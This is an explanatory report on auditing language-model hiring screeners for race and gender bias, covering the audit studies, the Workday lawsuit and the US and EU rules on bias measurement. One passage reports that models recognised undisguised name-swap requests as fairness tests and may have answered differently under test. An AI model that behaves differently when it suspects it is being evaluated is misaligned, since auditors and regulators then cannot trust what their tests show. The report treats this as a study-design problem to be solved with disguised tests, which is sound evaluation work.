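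Testing each of three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests. The selections significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. (Since 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number, the race figures may combine several cutoffs.) The selections significantly favoured male names in 51.9% of tests and female names in 11.1%. In pairwise comparisons of the four combinations of race and gender, Black men fared worst.

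| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% |

The names also differed in how common they were. Mistral has not released its training data, so Wilson and Caliskan counted each name in Dolma, a public corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens. For the main test they chose White names about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black ones, because the White population of the United States is about 5.5 times as large as the Black population. When they used White names as frequent as the Black ones, the result reversed, with selections favouring Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

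This suggests that the models preferred common names, so a low mention share in the training text could disadvantage applicants with rare names. Black applicants could still be disadvantaged as a result, since their names may well be rarer on average than those of White applicants. Tokenization is one possible mechanism, because Nayeem and Rafiei found that rarer names are more often split into several tokens.

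But the second test changed more than frequency. It replaced White names such as John and Hope with others such as Wilbert and Aileen, which may suggest a different age or social class. Some of the counts are also doubtful, because the names included "May", "Hope", "Virginia" and "Kenya", words that mostly do not refer to a person in a corpus. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to train the same model on versions of a corpus that differ only in how often a name appears.

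### From a share of tests to a size of disadvantage

The 85.1% figure is the share of tests that found a statistically significant difference in favour of White names, not the share of places that went to White applicants. A large test can detect a very small difference. If a model selected 10,000 résumés, 5,150 with White names and 4,850 with Black ones, the test would count as favouring White names, just as it would if all 10,000 had White names.

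In their reanalysis of this experiment, Wilson and colleagues make the same objection. One of the few effect sizes they could quote from the original paper was a roughly 10% advantage for White names when GritLM, one of the three models, screened accountants. However, they overstate the result when they interpret 85.1% as the chance that White candidates will outrank equally qualified Black ones in a new set. Each test combined many rankings, so the advantage in a single ranking could be much less reliable.

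GritLM's average impact ratio of 0.763 also needs a benchmark. The ratio compares White and Black men among the top 50 candidates for each job. It is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, whichever group has the lower rate, so it can never exceed 1 and chance pulls it below 1. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a White or a Black man, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in about 48% of cases, compared with 55% for GritLM.

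The coin toss is only a rough benchmark because the same strong résumé appears under many names, which tends to balance the selection. An unbiased ranking of the same résumés would be a better benchmark. GritLM was probably biased, since White men did better in all nine of its occupations, but the ratio alone exaggerates the bias.

### Callback gaps in fourteen models

Gao and colleagues followed the field experiments more closely. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. They prompted each of 14 language models with one applicant at a time for a "yes" or "no" on whether the person should get a phone interview.

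GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs. It said yes only to the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only to the Black-named one in 443. Pairs with the same answer add equally to both callback rates, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a gap, using only the pairs with different answers. With b for the pairs that favoured the White name and c for those that favoured the Black name, the statistic is

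(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 = 185.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If names made no difference on average, the results would behave like 1,396 coin tosses. They would divide about 698 to 698, and a split more uneven than 735 to 661 would occur only about one time in 20.

The table gives results for six of the models. A positive race gap favours White names, and a positive gender gap favours men.

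| Model | Year | Callback rate | Only White name got a yes | Only Black name got a yes | Race gap, points | McNemar's statistic | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 185.6 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23.2 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143.1 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 27.7 | −2.12 |
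| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104.3 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven of those gaps remained significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four models showed no significant gap. None of the 13 significantly favoured men either, and the largest gap in favour of women was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

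Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the 1.6 points Kline and his co-authors found among employers. But gaps in points are hard to compare when the overall callback rates are so different. In the 2004 experiment, a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for White names. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, so its gap meant only about 2% more callbacks for White names, although Black-named applicants were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

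A model can have a gap of zero and still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5 did, but the differences went almost equally in both directions. Some differences may be random, since commercial models can answer the same question differently even on settings meant to prevent it. Asking each question twice with the same name would show how many are random.

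Rankings can be unstable in the same way. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes a simulation in which every candidate in a pool had the same name, which was then replaced with another name for the whole pool. This changed the top candidate in 17% of pools of 10 and 45.5% of pools of 50. The simulation does not show which group benefits, but someone who loses first place because of such a change has been treated arbitrarily, even if the average gap between groups is zero.

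### Did later training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for White names from its pretraining text, that post-training in 2024 pushed models towards favouring minorities, and that better methods have since made them more neutral. The results for the three OpenAI models in the table fit this explanation, but it is inferred from release dates, and the paper reports no experiment on post-training.

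GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023, so the contrast between generations depends entirely on it. It was also post-trained with human feedback, so the presence of that stage cannot explain why the later models differ. GLM-5.1, the newest of the 14, favoured Black names more than all but one of the other models, which does not look like a general movement towards neutrality.

The paper also reports that models with a larger gap in favour of White names tended to have a larger gap in favour of men, and takes this as a sign of a common cause. Across the 13 models with figures for both gaps, the correlation is about 0.3. Without GPT-3.5 it is about −0.07, so the relationship is absent among the later models.

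Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, got a different result when they tested GPT-3.5. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of recorded interviews. They changed names, titles and pronouns to produce eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

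The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5, the only model that favoured White and male names in Gao and colleagues' audit, was about average here, so it favoured the opposite groups. The jobs, the application materials and the form of the answer all differed between the audits, and OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5. Any of these could explain the disagreement, so it is risky to attribute a difference between two models to their release dates.

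A later version of the Texas audit covered 11 models and found the same pattern. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the differences were often only a few percentage points and may reflect overcorrection in post-training. Researchers could test this conjecture on open models, whose developers often publish a version from before post-training. They could give both versions the same pairs of applicants and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the gap changed direction between the two, post-training would be the likely cause.

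The direction of the bias can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model gave male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%. The difference for GPT-4o-mini was $899 a year, although the same model favoured women in the callback audit.

The salary audit, however, also changed how the résumés described candidates, using phrases such as "technical lead" in male versions and "people manager" in female versions. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and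 the descriptions accounted for the rest.

### Can the audit detect bias at all?

When an audit finds no bias, either the model is fair or the audit is too weak to detect the bias. A positive control helps to tell these apart. The auditor introduces a difference that ought to affect the results and checks that it does.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) first confirmed that three current models responded to real differences in candidates' quality. It then tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, the instructions more casual, and the job description more concerned with "culture fit". Racial and gender bias remained very small throughout. An apparent preference for more experienced candidates came mostly from how the researchers constructed the résumés. The open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status, so a test that changed only names might have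 missed these effects.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, the newest in any of these audits: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients by rating them, making a yes-or-no decision, or ranking four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2).

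These figures are averages over five models, so one model could still have a gap. Qwen3.5, one of the five, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. A gap of that size in one model would move the average by only about 0.2 points, so the two audits do not necessarily conflict. Four of the five models also rated Black-named applicants slightly higher, by an average of 0.047 on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction either.

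As a positive control, Vohra and Ravikiran altered some of the rankings of emergency patients by a known amount. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller estimate included zero. The audit could therefore detect a large bias reliably but might miss a small one.

The researchers also looked for signs that models recognise an audit. The purpose is easy to guess when a model is asked to rank four applications that differ only in the name. When asked later what such a request was for, the models called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They had ranked all four applicants equally in every case, but they did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models may simply have been following the instructions, which permitted ties, so the equal ranks may reveal little about how they would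 rank real candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their conclusions about ranking on disguised tests, in which the four applications also differed in quality. Across many groups of four, each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. Only 2% of the models' unprompted explanations described these requests as fairness tests.

### Order, wording and realistic context

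In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. An auditor who always put the White name first would mistake this advantage for racial bias. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* avoids a related mistake by giving models two different CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, and then swapping the names so that neither gender always has the better CV.

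Comparing candidates can also produce different results from rating them separately. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models choosing between a man and a woman with matched qualifications picked the woman more often, although they gave men and women nearly equal ratings when scoring them separately. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported a similar reversal between ratings and rankings by race. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring and did not find it.

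The researchers nearly reported a false effect of prompt wording. A reworded prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' results by 0.32, but the groups in that test had received different applications. When the comparison used the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01. An audit's main advantage is that it compares identical qualifications, and analysing only part of the data can remove that advantage.

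Gaebler and colleagues' results changed little when they varied the prompt. They produced four new wordings of their instructions by having GPT-4 translate them into another language and back. They also removed the interview transcripts, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, and replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. In each case, GPT-3.5 still rated women and minorities moderately higher.

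Adding realistic details to a prompt may matter more than changing its wording. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Minimal But Conditional* found only small effects of race and gender under adverse prompts, but it tested different models and made different additions to the prompts. An employer should therefore run the audit with its own job descriptions and instructions rather than a researcher's one-line prompt.

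### What else a name conveys

A first name can suggest a person's age, education, income or country of birth as well as race. If one name is common in rich families and another in poor ones, a difference in their callback rates could reflect class as much as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's applications, therefore treats its names as only a coarse proxy for perceived race and warns that its Hispanic names do not isolate race.

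Rejecting applicants because of the social class their names suggest is no fairer to them than rejecting them because of race, but the distinction matters to someone trying to fix the model. Giving Black and White candidates names that suggest similar incomes would help separate the two explanations. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* found that newer models were less biased about race and gender but still had substantial biases about educational background, which is a reason to examine class directly.

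Models may also fail to associate a name with the race or gender the auditor intended. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking each model to state the candidates' race and gender. Most models gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time. If a model does not recognise a name as Black or White, the audit will understate the model's bias.

As in the biography experiments, Gaebler and colleagues could still predict applicants' race and gender from the text that remained after names and pronouns were deleted. A screener that receives no names will always have a gap of zero in a name-swap audit, even if it penalises a college or a way of speaking associated with one group.

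### Fair but wrong

A screener that chose candidates at random would also pass a name-swap audit, so Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models can recognise the better candidate. Starting from real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé with every required qualification. They then made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications.

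A valid screener should choose the candidate who has all the other's relevant qualifications and more. If two candidates have the same qualifications, it should decline to choose. The table gives the results for software engineering jobs. The last column comes from a further test based on anonymised real résumés posted on Reddit.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals | Chose the better candidate, real résumés |
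|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% | 92% |

The two measures have to be read together. Llama 3.3 70B appears to do very well at treating equals equally, but it often declined to choose even when one candidate was better. The small Llama usually picked a winner between equals, sometimes with a false justification such as better formatting. All the models did worse when candidates differed by one qualification, which is probably the most common situation when hundreds of similar people apply. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of those cases, depending on which model had written the résumés.

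When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they selected White men at the lowest rate overall. GPT-5's selections were nearly balanced, but Claude Sonnet 4's were not, although it was the best at recognising qualifications. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed.

Castleman and colleagues call the preference for women and Black candidates possible evidence of "over-alignment", meaning that training against bias went too far. Gao and colleagues make a similar suggestion, but nobody has tested either one by comparing a model before and after that training. The way the résumés signaled demographics may also have contributed to the preference. Some listed an award from a professional association for the candidate's demographic group. Associations for women or Black engineers are familiar, but if the equivalent for White men was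 an association of White men, a model could have reacted to how unusual that is.

### When qualifications differ between groups

Name-swap audits hold qualifications constant, but qualifications may differ between groups in a real applicant pool. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built a set of 60,884 artificial résumés to study disparities from both group identity and qualifications. They drew age, race, gender, education and location from US census surveys, which preserved the relationships among these traits in the population, and added typical names and lengths of work experience.

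They then divided the effect of race or gender on a model's score into parts. One part passes through education and experience, which an employer may be able to defend as relevant to the job, and another passes through names and addresses, which are proxies for race or gender. Suppose men in an applicant pool have more experience on average, which raises their mean score by two points, while the model gives female names two extra points. The mean scores of women and men will be equal, so comparing averages would miss the two-point preference for women that a name-swap audit would detect.

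Yu and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and résumé format on five occupations, and also gave some models résumés as images with a photograph. In 53 of 120 cases, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect on the scores. In six, opposing effects almost cancelled out. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of race or gender in eight of 20 comparisons.

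The method separates direct effects from proxy effects less cleanly than it appears to. In 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, Yu and colleagues found a "direct" effect that passed through neither the qualifications nor the proxies. But a model that receives only a résumé can respond only to what is in it. The analysis combined variables with many values into broader categories, so if it grouped names this way, part of the direct effect may come from individual names.

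The division also depends on which features the auditor considers legitimate. Yu and colleagues classify education as relevant to the job, but a degree may be unnecessary for some advertised jobs. For those jobs, a disparity that arises through education would also need justification, and a name-swap audit would never detect it.

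## Mobley v. Workday and the laws on measuring bias in hiring software

Researchers can test a model for bias by sending it the same résumé under two names, but a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and the makeup of their training data is not public.

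### The claims and the vendor's liability

Mobley alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he originally claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. The federal laws he relied on apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday replied that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it.

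In July 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, and let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The law firm Seyfarth notes that she compared Workday's tools with spreadsheets and email. Employers delegate no responsibility to those programs, whereas Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others, which is traditionally the employer's job.

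A judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Lin relied on the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and on his allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data, but she did not decide whether the data was biased.

The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), Columbus' BIN 1230 reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which are more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, 100 applications would all fail about once in 2,700 cases. With half that chance, perhaps because the jobs were popular, this would happen about once in 50 cases.

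The timing of the rejections is better evidence of automation, since some arrived within an hour of the application and outside business hours. But an automatic rejection can have a lawful cause, such as an applicant's answer to a question about work permits. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare groups of applicants. The plaintiffs also suggest that a tool could have inferred Mobley's race from his résumé, which lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

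### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. HR Dive quotes her reply: "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired the year before.

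Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately.

Her ruling of June 22, 2026 concerned claims the plaintiffs added later. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes its main effects. Applicants from outside California can sue under the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Workday can be held liable under this law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

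A disability claim also survived. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can treat medical leave, or a pattern of treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. This claim about proxies does not require the tool to have anyone's diagnosis. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She also struck out the theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same tools on its own applicants.

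Workday says the claims are false and that its tools make no hiring decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report on the ruling. The company also says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

### Workday's defence and the missing measurements

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, which are arguments rather than findings.

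Workday says that its customers decide whom to reject, whether to switch on each feature, and how to configure it. The three disputed features compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday also says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data. If so, a skewed association in one feature's training data would be weak evidence about the other two.

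The company also argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The expert also did not analyse age, because the data the parties had exchanged did not include it. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for the age claim, the only one that thousands of people have already joined.

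Workday also makes a less persuasive argument from the plaintiffs' declarations, which report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, wherever they applied. A better test would be whether the gap between older and younger applicants' selection rates changed after employers switched a feature on partway through the period.

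Workday told Fortune (2025) that its AI looks only at qualifications and is not trained to use or even identify protected characteristics. This design prevents the AI from using race or age directly, but the AI could still use proxies like those Amazon's tool penalised. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this.

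Workday's own bias tests might help settle the matter, but the plaintiffs cannot see them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled on May 29, 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, which were run for legal advice, and the company had not submitted them to a regulator. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers.

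Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but it lets a vendor advertise its testing while keeping the results secret. Laws that require companies to publish measurements prevent this.

### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws may then apply. The law also does not require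 ratios for age or disability, the subject of two of Mobley's original claims.

For tools that produce a score, the rules base the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews far fewer than half of applicants. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, group B makes up a fifth of applicants, and its average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower than group A's. The published impact ratio, measured at the median, would be 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the impact ratio for interviews would be 0.65, which does not satisfy it.

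An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several of a vendor's customers, if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives small employers a usable sample, but it can hide the results at any one employer.

| Invented data | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers | 25,000 of 50,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.900 |
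| One small employer | 200 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 0.400 |
| Pooled audit | 25,200 of 50,400 | 4,520 of 10,100 | 0.895 |

The small employer's applicants barely change the pooled ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.895 even though the tool recommends group B applicants there at two-fifths the rate of group A applicants. The pymetrics records showed that pooled figures can hide such gaps in practice.

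Many employers may not publish anything. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

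Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the city first has to discover that an employer uses such a tool, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know about. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says that the department had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

An employer without an audit is not always violating the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. An employer that treats a score as one minor factor among several can conclude that its tool is exempt. Workday's statement that its customers keep full control of hiring fits this exemption well. If the law covered more tools, the published audits would better show which tools employers use.

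### Federal retreat and the state rules

The federal government has moved away from outcome tests. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making enforcement of disparate-impact liability a low priority for agencies. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted. The news site Forkast reports that the EEOC is shifting its attention to intentional discrimination under its new enforcement plan.

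An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring them. A low impact ratio does not win such a case by itself, because an employer can defend a practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants also now have less help from an agency that can investigate employers and demand their records, which the Workday plaintiffs have struggled to obtain.

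Several states have adopted rules of their own, but few require employers to publish a measurement.

| State | What the rules do about bias | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Forbid discriminatory use of automated systems; treat the quality and results of bias testing as relevant evidence; require employers to keep records for four years | October 1, 2025 |
| Illinois | Forbid AI use that has a discriminatory effect, and the use of ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups; require notice | January 1, 2026 |
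| Colorado | Require notice, human review of adverse decisions, and records kept for at least three years | January 1, 2027 |

Under California's rules, an employer can cite good bias testing in its defence, which gives it a reason to test even though the rules do not require it. The employer would probably have to disclose the results to use them this way, so the defence partly offsets the incentive to keep tests privileged.

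The Illinois ban on ZIP codes is unusual because it names a particular proxy. Compliance is easy to check, but the biography experiments suggest that removing one proxy often leaves many others. An older Illinois law is closer to New York's approach. Under it, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who advance and those who do not. An employer can avoid reporting by having a person help choose.

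Colorado has retreated furthest. Its 2024 act would have required annual impact assessments, but the state replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. Argento, Gordon and Wang, in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*, note that only the state's attorney general can enforce the new version. It makes the developer and the employer each liable for their own share of the fault in discrimination, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). Dividing that fault would require establishing whether a gap came from the developer's training data or the employer's settings, which is harder than measuring the gap.

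*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### The EU's test of training data

The EU's AI Act regulates the data directly. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test such systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on, and reflect the setting where it will be used.

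This wording supports using applicants, rather than the general population, as the reference for a representation ratio. For a tool that screens nurses in Portugal, the relevant people are those who apply for nursing jobs there. But the Act gives no minimum ratio or sample size, so two developers could read "sufficiently" very differently.

Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Without that permission, they might have no lawful way to check whether a group is missing from the data.

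These requirements were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU backed December 2, 2027 as the new date.

### Testing outcomes or testing data

An outcome test can detect a disparity whatever its cause, including biased labels, proxies and an employer's own settings. The auditor does not need the vendor's training data, which is often secret. But the tool must first make decisions about people, and the auditor needs to know which groups they belong to and have data on enough of them. A data test can reveal a problem before the tool rejects anyone. It can also help identify a remedy, such as collecting more examples from one group.

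The tests can give different results for the same screener. In a hypothetical example, group B makes up 20% of applicants and is as well qualified as group A, and the screener recommends 30% of group A.

| Situation | Group B's share of the training data | Representation ratio | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples, so the screener picks from group B almost at random | 2% | 0.10 | 30% | 1.00 |
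| Enough examples, but assessors wrongly marked half of the qualified people as unqualified | 20% | 1.00 | 15% | 0.50 |

The first problem shows up in the representation ratio but not in the impact ratio, even though many qualified people in group B lose their places to unqualified people. The second shows up only in the impact ratio. With few applicants, though, the second gap might not be statistically significant, and an auditor could miss it too.

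A developer who followed all of Article 10 might catch the wrong labels, because the duty to look for bias covers more than group sizes. Someone would have to reassess a sample of past applicants without seeing the original decisions, which takes far more work than counting applicants. The Act also requires developers to report, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups. Those results could reveal the random choices in the first situation, if the developer knows which applicants were actually qualified.

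The experiments on training data give some reason to prefer outcome tests if a regulator can choose only one kind of test. Ceccon and colleagues often found that removing most of a group's examples did little to change the gap between groups, so a poor representation ratio is an unreliable sign of harm. On the other hand, if the employees used to train a model included no Black people, pymetrics could have learned of the risk from a data test before release.

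Data tests are also harder to apply to screeners built on general-purpose language models. The vendor may have written only the instructions for another company's model, so it cannot count who wrote or appears in that model's pretraining text. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not to break it down by demographic group. An employer can still measure whom such a screener recommends for each job.
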